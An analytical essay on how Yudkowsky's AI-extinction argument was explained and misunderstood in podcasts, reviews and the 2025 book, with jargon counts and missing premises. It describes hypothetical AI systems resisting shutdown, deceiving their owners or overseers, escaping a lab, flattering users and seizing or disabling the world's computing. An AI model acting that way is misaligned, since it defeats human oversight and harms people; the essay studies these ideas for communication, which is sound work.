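Hanania misunderstood Yudkowsky's strawberry example. He remembered Yudkowsky saying that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of copying a strawberry without destroying the world. He then asked why, if you could tell it to copy a strawberry, you couldn't also tell it "don't make us regret this". Yudkowsky's point was that we can't reliably give an AI either goal. Hanania had repeated the claim almost correctly while still assuming that programmers type the goals in. Hanson didn't correct him. He compared the AI to a genie that grants wishes too literally, which also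 assumes that the AI adopts the goal it is told.

Hanson shows a much better understanding of the argument he rejects. He told AI Impacts that, in Yudkowsky's scenario, AI improves so fast in one place that nobody can influence it afterwards. People can therefore act only beforehand, and they have to start early because they can't predict when it will happen. He called this "perfectly plausible" for anyone who accepts the scenario, but he thought the scenario unlikely because most innovation comes from many small advances. Yudkowsky could probably accept that summary, and repeating the argument to Hanson would be pointless. Hanson said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance might change his mind. He can understand the argument and still be wrong. In the same interview, he put AI at least a century away, which looks far too slow given the progress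 since.

An author who judges the paraphrases in this test can reject all of them. It would be fairer to write the steps down first and let someone else who accepts the argument judge. Surveys of whether people who know the concepts are more worried can't replace the test, because recognizing the terms isn't enough to pass it. The test also works better one step at a time, since a critic can understand one step and misread another. Pope could explain the comparison with evolution well enough to criticize it in detail, but in the same post he misread a remark about whether AI gets smarter as it runs.

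## Whether the interviews used the terms

Nobody said "orthogonality", "corrigibility" or "pivotal act" on Bankless, either in the February 2023 interview or in the follow-up session where Yudkowsky answered listeners' questions. *Full Transcript*, a lightly edited text of both on LessWrong, contains none of these terms, though "pivotal act" appears in a reader's comment below it. The best-known insider terms therefore can't be why any listeners got lost in the interview.

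### The counts

The table shows how many times anyone said each term, including plurals, on Bankless and in the 2018 Harris interview, for which MIRI published a complete transcript. It leaves out the Fridman, Patel, EconTalk and Klein interviews, where the totals could be quite different.

| Term | Harris, 2018 | Explained at first use? | Bankless, 2023 | Explained at first use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
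| Orthogonality | 3 | Yes | 0 | – |
| Corrigibility | 1 | Yes | 0 | – |
| Pivotal act | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Instrumental convergence | 1 | Yes | 0 | – |
| Utility function | 9 | No | 3 | No |
| Gradient descent | 5 | No, but at the second use | 6 | No |
| Out of distribution | 0 | – | 1 | No |

The "yes" for orthogonality is a little generous. Yudkowsky's first definition in the Harris interview described an intelligence with "no defects of reflectivity", without saying that reflectivity means thinking about one's own thinking. Harris had to ask what was orthogonal to what, and then what "orthogonal" meant.

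Even so, Yudkowsky and Harris explained all the terms that belong to the AI risk debate. They didn't explain "utility function", which comes from economics and decision theory, and were slow to explain "gradient descent", which comes from machine learning. Yudkowsky probably thought that orthogonality was a special idea that needed an introduction and that everyone knew what a utility function was. He had described the underlying ranking of outcomes to Harris earlier, but he called it a "preference ordering" and never connected the two terms.

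On Bankless, "utility function" probably did little harm, because Yudkowsky had just said that the AI cares about something that has nothing to do with you. "Gradient descent" came at a worse moment. He had explained at length that natural selection shaped people to spread their genes and that they now use condoms. He then said that gradient descent would do something similar but weirder. A listener who didn't know that gradient descent is the usual way of adjusting an AI's numbers in training heard a long story about evolution compared to something unfamiliar. Soon afterwards Hoffman asked what the parallel with AI was.

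When Yudkowsky made the same comparison in 2018, he described gradient descent as "the current big-deal machine learning training technique". That short description would have shown the Bankless audience why he was talking about evolution. Gradient descent is the clearest case in either interview of an unexplained term interrupting the argument.

### Hosts who knew the vocabulary

Harris had read *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* and had met Yudkowsky at a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He brought up corrigibility himself and explained it as the ability to tell a machine, "that's not what we meant, come back". He also kept asking for definitions for his listeners, including for "mindcrime", which means creating conscious simulated beings that suffer. Yudkowsky called it "a pretty terrible term" and was fairly sure he hadn't invented that one.

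Patel knew the vocabulary too, but didn't explain it. About nine minutes into their interview, he introduced orthogonality as the next topic and immediately asked whether people bred to be both friendly and intelligent would stay friendly. Over the next twelve minutes he mentioned "stochastic gradient descent" and "the shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that people in AI use to represent whatever alien thing may lie behind a chatbot's polite surface. The chapter list for the Dwarkesh Podcast interview shows another section on orthogonality more than two hours in.

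On Bankless, Adams told Yudkowsky that he had read a lot of his writing and had heard the Harris interview. But in an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams admitted that he didn't know enough to disagree with anything Yudkowsky had said. The hosts had planned to spend the last part of the episode on cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but dropped this because it seemed pointless by then.

These three interviews fit the idea that the famous terms come up when the host already knows them, but the evidence is weak because five years separate the Harris interview from the other two, and Yudkowsky may have changed his habits. The interviews also suggest that a well-prepared host doesn't necessarily help a lay listener, since Patel used his knowledge to skip definitions, whereas Harris used his to ask for them.

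The Bankless hosts added their own jargon. Adams asked Yudkowsky to "steel-man" his critics, meaning to put their case in its strongest form, and called the whole situation "a giant Moloch trap". In the follow-up session, Hoffman explained Moloch as coordination failure, in which people who would all gain by sticking to an agreement each have a reason to break it. He added that Bankless listeners already knew the idea. People who came to the show only for the AI episode probably didn't know it.

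### Phrases that Bankless left unexplained

Yudkowsky's most frequent unexplained phrase on Bankless was "giant inscrutable matrices", which he used eight times, starting with his second answer about ChatGPT. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a modern AI consists mostly of such grids. The phrase summarises a large part of step 3 of the seven, that the AI's abilities are stored in numbers that nobody wrote by hand and nobody knows how to read. A listener who thinks programmers type in an AI's behaviour could take the phrase as a complaint about untidy code.

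Yudkowsky used "security mindset", meaning the habit of expecting each defence to fail, three times. When Adams asked why other smart people in the field weren't as alarmed, Yudkowsky replied that those who know the arguments and still disagree "lack security mindset". Much later he illustrated the phrase with passwords. An ordinary engineer puts a password on a system, while a more careful one also assumes that somebody will steal the password file, and so stores only scrambled versions of the passwords, with random characters mixed in before the scrambling. Cryptocurrency investors may well have known what the phrase meant, but other listeners would have understood only that the critics were missing something.

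"For loops" also came up three times. Yudkowsky warned that if someone did build an AI with limits, somebody else would steal it and take "the bounds off the for loops", and the world would end. A for loop is code that repeats an instruction, usually a fixed number of times. Taking the bounds off would let the AI do as much thinking as its computers allow. The warning depends on a safe AI being safe partly because it was restricted, so that a thief could make it deadly without inventing anything.

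Yudkowsky partly explained each of these three phrases, but only the second time he used it. He added that the matrices contain numbers "nobody understands at all", gave the password example, and said that limits on for loops mean not throwing all your computing power at a problem. Explaining the phrases the first time would have taken no longer.

He left other expressions unexplained. He expected the interview to do more harm than good "in the modal universe", meaning the most likely course of events. In the follow-up session he imagined "Omega" arriving from a distant supercluster of galaxies to pay a superintelligence for correct answers. He had told Harris in 2018 that Omega is a stock character in philosophy papers, but he didn't tell the Bankless audience.

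He also cited "Laplace's rule of induction" in reply to people who dismissed him because earlier predictions of doom had failed. If all you know is that people once said the same about nuclear weapons, he argued, the rule gives AI at most a one in three chance of destroying the world, but you can do better by learning how the technology works. He gave the result without the calculation. The rule takes the number of times something has happened plus one, and divides it by the number of chances it has had plus two. Nuclear weapons had one chance and the world survived, so the answer is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3.

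A commenter on *Full Transcript* complained about tangents and "idioms that end up being walls". The commenter also referred to an essay Yudkowsky had posted the year before, so someone with less background would presumably have struggled with more of the idioms.

Adams asked what living with a superintelligence would be like. In a single long answer, Yudkowsky talked about chess programs, research funding, an AI that can write the next AI, the advantage of hiding its intentions, and a way it might kill everyone. Hoffman then remarked that they "sped run" several concepts. He wanted to go back to the alignment problem, "AI escape velocity" and AIs to which people are like ants. Yudkowsky hadn't used the term "AI escape velocity". He had talked about a "critical threshold" after which progress "snowballs", so listeners now had two labels for one idea and still no explanation of why it should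 happen. At the end of the follow-up session, Adams thanked Yudkowsky for a "400-level introduction", a number that American universities usually use for advanced courses.

### The pivotal act without its name

Near the end of the interview, Adams asked why Yudkowsky seemed more pessimistic than he had with Harris. Yudkowsky recalled a 2015 conference that led to the founding of OpenAI, and explained why he thought making AI open to everyone was a mistake. While explaining this, he mentioned things that might save the world, such as an AI that would "turn all the GPUs and the server clusters into Rubik's cubes". He said that anyone who stole such an AI could use it to destroy the world.

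This is the pivotal act from *AGI Ruin*, except that this version uses toys instead of fire. He gave part of the reason in the same sentence, saying it would stop the world from ending when somebody else built another AI a few weeks later. But the listener still has to work out why the safe AI couldn't simply protect people from the dangerous one, and why rivals would be only weeks behind.

He had filled in the first of these gaps for Harris. He said then that an AI simple enough for its makers to understand would be too weak to defend anyone against an unrestricted superintelligence, so it would have to stop other people from building one. His example was also milder. The AI would install off switches in all the GPUs and use them only if someone seemed to be going too far. He called this "a very narrow, non-ambitious task", but few people outside the field would describe taking control of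 the world's computer chips that way.

In the Bankless follow-up, Yudkowsky warned twice that nobody should try the Rubik's cube plan, for the same reason as in *AGI Ruin*. He had chosen the example because it would still be easier than getting an AI to solve alignment. People who heard only the main interview missed both warnings and could have thought he wanted it done.

He may have made the idea harder to look up by leaving out its name. Someone who hears "pivotal act" can search for it and find a definition, along with Critch's objections. A search for GPUs and Rubik's cubes is much less likely to turn these up. He could have described the idea in plain words and then given its name.

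### Three answers with missing premises

In the follow-up session, Adams pointed out that people mostly ignore other animals rather than kill them all, and that many species live alongside us. He asked why an AI wouldn't treat us the same way. Yudkowsky replied that people are smarter than chickens but haven't yet outdone natural selection. People have a reason to keep cows because they can't build anything better at turning grass into meat. A superintelligence, he said, could design something better than whatever people have to offer.

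A child would know most of these words, but the answer is about animals that people find useful, and Adams had asked about the ones they ignore. To get from his question to Yudkowsky's conclusion, a listener needs these premises:

- The AI would want all the energy and matter it could get.
- It would be powerful enough to take them everywhere, so that nobody stayed out of its way as an ant in a forest stays out of ours.
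- It would place no value at all on leaving people alone.

Yudkowsky had supplied much of this a few minutes earlier, when Adams asked why the AI couldn't just leave Earth. He said it could spread through the universe slightly sooner if it first used up the energy on Earth's surface. It would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them, but he thought getting it to care a tiny bit was as hard as getting it to care completely. He compared this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally, which still needs someone to write all of Windows 11. The comparison is easy to dispute, because even incomplete concern for people might do some good. But a listener who remembered his answer would have known why he didn't expect the AI to leave people alone.

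Hoffman raised an idea from the Bankless chat group that every AI will learn human values because they are embedded in the human-produced data it learns from. Yudkowsky saw "a distant glimmer of hope" in this. An AI trained on human writing would understand some things about people, and researchers might be able to point to human values within that understanding. But an AI could predict people without storing "valid morality under reflection" as a separate, labelled piece, and nobody has an obvious way to make the AI's plans follow it.

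The phrase about reflection means roughly the values people would still hold after thinking them through. Explaining it wouldn't have helped much, because Hoffman's question assumed that an AI that learns our values also adopts them. Yudkowsky needed to explain that an AI can learn to predict what people write without wanting what they want, a premise that one of Fridman's listeners had also missed. Instead, he went directly to the problem of finding morality inside the AI, which makes sense only to someone who has already given up Hoffman's assumption.

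Adams then asked whether people could get a "reasonably intelligent, maybe almost superintelligent AI" to tell them how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would know the solution, but would share it only if it wanted to. To make it want to, people would already need to have solved alignment.

That is a good reply about a superintelligence, but Adams had asked about something weaker. For that case, the argument also needs the premise that no AI is both clever enough to find the solution and too limited to mislead us about it. Yudkowsky gave some reasons to believe this. He said that solving alignment takes knowledge of people, computers and hostile opponents, and that it would be harder to tell whether an AI was lying about its answer than to check a claim about the strength of sapphire. But he never stated the premise itself, which is a major point of dispute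 in alignment research. A listener who found the answer too quick might have understood every word and noticed the step that some experts reject.

### Why a jargon checker would miss "alignment"

The De-Jargonizer, a program by Rakedzon and colleagues, marks jargon in a text by looking up how often each word appeared on BBC websites between 2012 and 2015. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 pairs of scientific abstracts and lay summaries of the same articles. As expected, it found more jargon in the abstracts.

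The De-Jargonizer checks one word at a time. It would almost certainly flag "orthogonality" and "corrigibility", but nobody said either word on Bankless, and Harris's listeners heard both explained. It would probably pass "utility function" and "gradient descent", because the BBC writes about utility companies, steep gradients on cycling routes and people of Irish descent. "Pivotal act" and "out of distribution" are also made up of ordinary words. It might flag "matrices", but a writer who changed the word to "grids" would still have to explain why nobody can read them.

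"Alignment" would very likely pass, because it is common enough in its everyday senses. Adams promised early on that they would get into what it meant. Hoffman later described it as a question of whether an AI would share our morality and ethics, but Yudkowsky never defined it. When Adams asked why it was so hard to align an AI with even basic morality, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't call that difficult. He said the difficult thing was getting an AI to copy a strawberry without destroying the world. He meant that the trouble starts long before morality comes up, but a listener could easily have concluded that morality was the easy part. He had been much clearer when Harris asked him to define the word. He told Harris that an aligned AI is one "where you can say what it's trying to do", whether that is curing Alzheimer's disease or bringing about a happy civilization.

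"Dignity" is even harder to recognise as jargon. Yudkowsky said on Bankless that if OpenAI kept its research secret and worked on safer systems, it would still fail but would have "died with more dignity". In a LessWrong essay the year before, he had proposed measuring dignity by how much an action improves humanity's odds of survival. Regular LessWrong readers would understand that secrecy might help slightly, while everyone else would probably think he was talking about honour.

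Most of the unexplained terms would have been easy to define. The phrases that Yudkowsky didn't explain at first use on Bankless included "utility function", "gradient descent", "out of distribution", "giant inscrutable matrices", "security mindset" and "for loops". Defining each of these six in fifteen words would have taken 90 words, or 36 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. Listeners would have followed the comparison with evolution more easily, so the complaint about vocabulary is partly right. But they would still have wondered why an AI couldn't ignore us, learn our values from our writing or help us with alignment, because the answers to those questions lacked premises. Vocabulary may account for more of the difficulty in the Patel interview, where the host himself brought in orthogonality and the shoggoth without explanation.

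## How hosts and commentators translated the arguments

Podcast hosts often restated Yudkowsky's claims in plainer words, which let him correct them and gave listeners some of the premises his answers had omitted. Reviewers and other podcasters made their own versions of his argument, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published one for general readers. Most of these versions are easier to follow than the original, but several leave out step 3 of the seven, the claim that an AI's makers can't reliably choose its goals.

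### Harris's questions in 2018

Harris began by asking Yudkowsky for definitions, starting with intelligence. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that wise people asked to define fire a few centuries ago would have described the bright, hot stuff that comes out of wood and left the theories for later. He likewise described intelligence as whatever lets humans, but not mice, go to the Moon. Harris suggested "the ability to meet goals" flexibly in many environments as a starting definition. Yudkowsky agreed but refined it to "squeezing the measure of possible futures higher in your preference ordering", meaning that an intelligent agent pushes events towards the outcomes it ranks highest. This covers agents who only partly get what they want, but Harris's version was good enough for the rest of the argument.

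Harris had also mentioned paperclips in passing, and he came back to them for people who had "not followed this conversation before". Yudkowsky believes he invented the example, in reply to someone who said we shouldn't stand in the way of beings smarter than us because they would create something worthwhile. He imagined an AI that accidentally ends up with a goal best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips. As people retold it, the example became a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe.

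He objected to the factory version because the people who build the first such AI won't be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips; they will want something sensible and fail to get it. The factory makes a better story, since people know how a careless order can backfire. But it teaches listeners that engineers should word their orders more carefully, which wouldn't help if they can't make an AI adopt the order.

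Harris then summed up the danger with a different example. If people gave a machine the goal of curing Alzheimer's disease, switching it off would get in the way of the cure, so they would need a machine that lets them switch it off anyway. He asked whether he and Yudkowsky were "still on the same map". Yudkowsky said they were and that he agreed with most of the summary, though he would normally go through it with a "giant pack of careful definitions", which was "possibly not for the best".

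The Alzheimer's example explains step 5 without technical terms. But Harris also said things could go wrong "even with the seemingly best goals put in", and earlier he had said these systems would have no goals except the ones we put there. Yudkowsky had just explained that putting a goal in is the hard part. He did not point out the difference, so a listener could easily have finished this part of the interview still picturing the paperclip factory.

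### Corrections on Bankless

Yudkowsky interrupted the Bankless hosts more readily. When Hoffman said that superintelligent AIs might be able to "enslave us", Yudkowsky cut in with "They don't enslave you", and Adams added, "Murder, David. Kill all of us." The correction matters because someone who expects enslavement is imagining an AI that has a use for people and might bargain with them. "Murder" is also misleading because it suggests malice, and Adams soon asked why the AI would hate us. Yudkowsky said that it would neither hate nor love anyone, which Hoffman correctly restated as "It's indifferent to you."

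Adams thought a superintelligence would know every move in advance, and Yudkowsky corrected him. Without that assumption, the claim is easier to believe and the danger is harder to escape, since an AI that needed perfect foresight would lose to a single surprise.

Hoffman thought nobody could know anything about what happens after AI starts to improve itself. He called this point an "event horizon", like the edge of a black hole, and asked Yudkowsky whether he agreed. Yudkowsky disagreed, using the Stockfish comparison from step 6. To him, an AI that left people alive and their atoms unused would be like Stockfish making a stupid move and failing to win.

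This correction turned Hoffman's noncommittal remark into a definite forecast, but it relied on a premise that the chess comparison can't support. Stockfish's goal is to win, but nobody knows what a future AI's goal will be. The forecast can therefore convince only listeners who already accept step 4, that the AI's goal will probably not include human welfare.

Yudkowsky's own comparison caused the most practical misunderstanding. He asked the hosts to imagine that people could make nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent. Bigger heaps of it spit out more gold, until one is large enough to ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate that size. Hoffman, who had just been talking about start-ups that use ChatGPT, took this to mean that the sky will ignite if everyone keeps hammering ChatGPT for gold.

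Yudkowsky answered, "Well, no." He said people can run ChatGPT as often as they like, because running it doesn't make it smarter, and that the danger comes from laboratories building more powerful systems. Without the correction, a listener might have thought that using ChatGPT less would reduce the danger. The mistake was easy to make, because "gold" could mean the money start-ups earn from an existing AI or the money laboratories hope to earn from the next one.

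Adams got a more exact claim out of Yudkowsky by comparing AI with global warming, which gives people decades of visible warning. He asked whether an AI disaster would come too fast for anyone to notice. Yudkowsky put the idea formally, predicting that "superintelligence will kill everyone before non-superintelligent AIs have killed one million people". Events could prove this prediction wrong, unlike his vivid scenarios of sudden death.

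The questions Adams asked on behalf of "the 10-year-old in me" worked best when the reply was short. He understood at once why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad one. When he asked why everyone couldn't just agree to be careful, as countries have managed not to destroy the world with nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky said that AI was much harder because the heads of the laboratories were contemptuous of the problem, politicians didn't understand it and no one could calculate what size of AI would be dangerous. That answered the question, but Yudkowsky went on to talk about password files, American health agencies during the Covid pandemic, ultraviolet lamps and colliding robot cars, and a ten-year-old would have had trouble picking out the answer.

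### Markets, evolution and ants

When Yudkowsky started to explain the efficient market hypothesis on Bankless, Adams stopped him: "We're all crypto investors here." Yudkowsky could then skip the explanation and describe how it feels to be outmatched. When your uncle has an elaborate story about why Microsoft shares will rise, you know he's wrong without checking the details, because if he were right, the price would already have risen. Yudkowsky asked listeners to feel the same way about any plan for outwitting a superintelligence.

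He also explained why an investor should expect to be outmatched by the market almost every time. If you knew better than the market about even one price in ten, you could trade only those and double your money every day. Nobody does that. He admitted exceptions, such as the fall and recovery of prices during Covid, when some of his friends made money.

People who have never thought about share prices would need the hypothesis explained first, and those who believe they can beat the market might reject it. A market also reflects better information than you have but has no goals, so the comparison supports the claim that humanity would lose a conflict (step 6) without giving a reason to expect one.

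The comparison with evolution is meant to explain how an AI could get goals that nobody chose. It was much less successful on Bankless. After hearing the long version, Hoffman concluded that his brain was "an accidental byproduct of this desire to reproduce" and a tool for that purpose. Yudkowsky's point was nearly the opposite, that people ended up wanting things other than reproduction. He replied that every organ in the body is a reproductive organ, which seemed to confirm Hoffman's reading. He then asked why training an AI for one thing should produce an AI that wants exactly that thing, but he never pointed out that Hoffman had drawn a different lesson from the comparison.

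Soares used a simpler version in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg. It resembles the sucralose example at step 3 but uses Oreos and Doritos as the inventions. Greenberg restated it as a liking for tasty food that once helped us survive and now makes us ill, and Soares said, "That's right." Listeners can follow it without knowing anything about genes. But eating too many Oreos harms the person who eats them, so the example doesn't explain why an AI's odd tastes would endanger anyone else.

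Listeners who think in terms of natural selection can get stuck too. The journalist Robert Wright wrote *The Moral Animal*, a popular book on evolutionary psychology. On Doom Debates in June 2026 (Shapira, *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*), he recalled an interview with Yudkowsky about 15 years earlier. Drawing on his knowledge of evolution, he had asked why an AI would seek power when it lacks the evolutionary history that makes humans seek it. He needed the argument for instrumental convergence, that power is useful for almost any goal, but he said the conversation had been too short to convince him.

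Wright returned to the subject with Shapira more than once. In October 2025 they recorded Wright's *Rationalism and AI Doomerism*, and its chapter list gives almost twelve minutes to "decoding Yudkowsky's key Darwinian metaphor". If an expert on Darwin and a long-time reader of Yudkowsky need twelve minutes for it, most people probably can't follow a guest who mentions ice cream in two sentences.

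Part of the trouble is that people compare AI with evolution for at least three reasons. Yudkowsky does it to show that a process can produce a mind with goals the process didn't select for. Wright does it to explain where AI gets its abilities. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discuss Wright's line that people have built "machines that create machines that think". In the 1980s, Wright assumed that programmers would have to tell a computer what words mean. Instead, they trained networks to predict the next word, and the networks developed their own way of representing meaning. Other networks learned to recognize images and developed edge detectors, which brains also have after millions of years of natural selection.

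The third use comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire instincts for survival and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find this unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Their criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's argument, which doesn't depend on competition among AIs. But a listener who has heard only that AI is "like evolution" can't tell which argument a speaker is making, or which one a critic has answered.

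The ant comparison needs no such preparation, because everyone knows that builders can destroy an anthill without hating ants. It shows how an AI could kill people through indifference. On Bankless, however, Adams used the comparison as a reason for hope. He pointed out that we mostly ignore ants unless they come into the house and raid the cereal boxes, and asked why an AI couldn't treat us the same way.

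He had a point, because builders clear one site and ants thrive elsewhere. For the comparison to imply extinction, a speaker has to add that the AI would want the whole planet, which is step 5. The comparison also starts with someone who has already decided to build, so it can't explain why an AI would have a project that its makers never wanted.

### The reply that present systems mostly behave

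By the autumn of 2025, millions of people used chatbots every day, and the chatbots mostly did what people asked. Interviewers were raising this as an objection, which Adams and Hoffman could hardly have done in early 2023. Klein put it to Yudkowsky in October. LessWrong members summarized Klein's case as saying that companies can already make their systems do roughly what we want most of the time, and can keep correcting the systems as they improve.

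One of those members called this "an alignment-by-default case", meaning that AI turns out well without any special breakthrough, and felt that Yudkowsky disdained the idea too much to engage with it. Another listed replies that the interview hardly touched, including that nobody can retrain an AI once it is powerful enough to refuse. Klein had restated the sceptics' view clearly enough for listeners to remember it, and they needed an equally clear answer.

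Greenberg asked Soares the same thing three times, and Soares answered with a thought experiment about two theories of our distant ancestors. In the first, they care about having as many descendants as possible. In the second, they care about food, sex and other things that happen to lead to descendants, and they will invent birth control when they can. Both theories predict that cleverer ancestors will have more children, so observing this doesn't show which theory is right. Similarly, an AI would look helpful in training whether it wanted to help or wanted something else that overlaps with helping. Soares therefore looks at the cases where the theories make different predictions.

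His main example was people whose chatbots fed their delusions. If you ask one of these chatbots what to do with a user who shows signs of psychosis, it says to tell them to get some sleep. In an actual conversation with such a user, it may tell them that they are the chosen one. The failure therefore occurs even though the chatbot can give the right answer, and it continued after the makers tried to stop it.

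Soares's reply is easy to follow and uses no jargon, but it assumes that both theories predict today's helpfulness equally well. A commenter on *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality* disagrees, writing that current AIs are far easier to align than anyone dreamed in the 2000s and that Yudkowsky should take this evidence into account. Suppose such helpfulness had a 95% chance under the hopeful theory and an 80% chance under the gloomy one. Someone who started with even odds would then raise the hopeful theory's probability from 50% to about 54%, a small increase.

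Soares also corrected the mistake that had gone uncorrected in Harris's interview. Greenberg brought up AIs that learn to play video games and find absurd ways to score, such as driving in circles to exploit a glitch instead of finishing the race. Soares distinguished two problems. One is choosing a target you won't regret when an AI pursues it as hard as it can. The other is getting the AI to pursue the target you chose and not something else. The racing game illustrates the first, but Soares considers the second more pressing. He admitted that the line between them is blurry. For instance, if a chatbot learned from users who clicked a thumbs-up button, its training data might not distinguish helping people from flattering them.

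Earlier, Greenberg had reduced the whole argument to a few plain words: we are creating powerful things with minds, and if they don't have good intentions or values, they might do us great harm. Soares accepted that as the gist but wanted less "might". If the AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, we tend to die as a side effect. He had also told Greenberg at the start that his first answer might be too abstract, and offered a choice of five questions to go into:

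- Can AIs get smarter?
- How do they get smarter?
- Why would they want weird things?
- Given that they want weird things, why would they kill us?
- How would they kill us?

Anyone can understand this list, and it lets the host choose the step that seems doubtful. It covers most of the seven steps, though it leaves out why there would be no second attempt.

### Commentators and explainers

Shapira has condensed the argument further. At a June 2026 conference in Berkeley, recorded in his *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, he defended three claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI): "Godlike ASI is coming soon", "We won't align the first ASIs" and "Even with aligned ASI, the equilibrium is lethal". People challenged him on one claim at a time, and the audience voted on when the next challenger should take over.

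The second claim adds the point that Yudkowsky had told him was missing from his two-part summary the previous September. But the list was for people who attend such conferences, and a newcomer would need help with "ASI", "align" and "equilibrium", which in economics means a situation that nobody can improve by changing course alone. The third claim isn't among the seven steps either, and someone could reject it and still expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone.

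He also uses a "Doom Train", described in Shapira's *Rationalist podcasts unite*, where each stop is an objection at which some people get off before reaching the conclusion. A speaker who knows that a listener got off at "machines can't want things" can skip the explanation of nanotechnology.

Shapira has also added to the jargon. He calls the study of what very intelligent systems do, whatever they are made of, "intellidynamics". He compares it with thermodynamics, which let engineers work out what any engine could achieve when mechanics knew only how to repair particular ones. The comparison explains why Yudkowsky might know something useful without being an expert on how a chatbot works internally. That explanation doesn't need the new word, though Wright uses it in his book *The God Test*.

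In the same interview, Wright told Shapira that experts are bad at communicating with non-experts, and that he has the same problem with subjects he has known for too long. He thought he had made one part of Yudkowsky's argument much more accessible than Yudkowsky had. He does this with examples, such as an AI agent negotiating the sale of his next book when no other publisher wants it. He wouldn't want the agent to admit that, but would want it to mention that he's having lunch with another publisher. He argued that people will therefore choose AIs that deceive, even if a clever AI wouldn't discover deception for itself.

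The situation is familiar to anyone who has sold a car, and it doesn't depend on alien minds or evolution. But it changes Yudkowsky's premise, because the agent deceives when its owner wants it to. The example therefore gives a reason to expect deceptive AI without showing that an AI would turn against its owner. Wright puts the chance of extinction within a century at only about 4 or 5% and is more worried about social upheaval.

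Readers have written plain summaries too. One commenter on Pope's reply to the Bankless interview, *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, summarised the dispute about ice cream in a few lines. The commenter said that evolution couldn't punish our ancestors for wanting ice cream, because there wasn't any, but researchers can punish an AI for doing things it shouldn't. A lay reader can follow this much faster than Pope's original. However, the summary leaves out that researchers have to notice the bad behaviour first, and Yudkowsky would object on that point.

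The LessWrong member who suggested explaining the argument at five levels of difficulty had in mind a series in which the expert talks to a child, a teenager, a university student, a graduate student and a fellow expert. For step 3, the five versions might look like this:

| Listener | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Child | You can teach a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. That doesn't mean the dog likes sitting. |
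| Teenager | A student can get top marks without caring about the subject. A chatbot practises until its answers get good marks, and nobody types in what it should care about. |
| University student | Training changes billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Several different aims could produce the same scores. |
| Graduate student | If users reward both help and flattery, the data may not separate the two, and the difference may appear only in situations that training didn't cover. |
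| Expert | Does training favour the intended goal over others that fit the data equally well, and what experiment could tell? |

The child's version contains the main premise, that behaviour that earns a reward needn't reveal what the learner wants. The later versions add reasons to believe it and the points where experts disagree. A podcast guest could start with the dog example and move down the table until the host objects.

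Some explainers are made for listeners who lack the background. The YouTuber Robert Miles, who suggested the word "corrigibility", makes videos about single ideas in AI safety, and the website AISafety.info answers newcomers' questions. People can start with whatever puzzles them, but they have to look for these explainers themselves after the podcast ends.

### The 2025 book as a translation

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replaced most of the technical terms with stories and everyday phrases. Yudkowsky had called modern AI "giant inscrutable matrices" on Bankless, but the book describes AIs as "grown" and not "crafted". To explain this, Soares gave Greenberg the example of an AI that tries to escape from a laboratory during a test. Programmers can't search its code for a line that reads "escape lab equals true" and change it to false, because nobody wrote such a line.

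Saying that AIs are grown conveys the same premise without mathematics. But people also grow wheat without understanding every gene in it, and they reliably get wheat. A listener may accept that AIs are grown and still expect them to turn out well, so the speaker also needs to give a reason to think they won't.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion but omits a condition. When Greenberg asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares said it would if people built it soon, with "anything remotely like modern methods". The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, includes the condition in one sentence, where everyone dies if companies succeed "at their current plans". A little later, it leaves the condition out and says that success in building AI smarter than humans at everything would mean the end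 of life on Earth. People who know only the book's title or that later sentence could think Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no safe method is possible.

Yudkowsky took many of the book's comparisons with him to Modern Wisdom. Some that LessWrong members noted from that interview each make one point and leave a different one open:

| Comparison | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
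| When you heat an ice cube, nobody can say where each molecule will go | You can predict an outcome without predicting the steps | Why this outcome would be extinction |
| Soldiers in 1825 guard a portal to 2025, and a tank comes through | An opponent may have weapons you can't imagine | Why it would attack |
| A video, sped up or slowed about a thousand times, makes people look almost like statues | An AI could think far faster than we do | What it would think about |
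| Companies sold leaded petrol and denied the harm, even to themselves | People may build something dangerous without being villains | Whether AI is dangerous in this way |
| Many people expected a nuclear war that never came, largely because leaders would have suffered too | Leaders can avoid a disaster that threatens them personally | Whether they will believe that AI does |

The ice cube analogy makes the same point as the Stockfish one for people who don't play chess. The leaded petrol example helps explain to newcomers why anyone would build such a thing, which is assumed in the seven steps.

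Reviewers were less impressed by comparisons with history. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) accepts that people have ignored real dangers, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl, but points out that many predicted catastrophes never happened. Its examples include Malthus's warnings about population, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own earlier expectation that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The objection is fair, because leaded petrol shows that a company's reassurances are poor evidence of safety, but readers still need separate evidence that superintelligence is a real danger.

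Barnett and colleagues complain more broadly that the book argues through parables and analogies. A parable can make a claim clear without giving any reason to believe it. That may be enough for readers who only needed help understanding the claim, but another parable won't help sceptics who already understand it.

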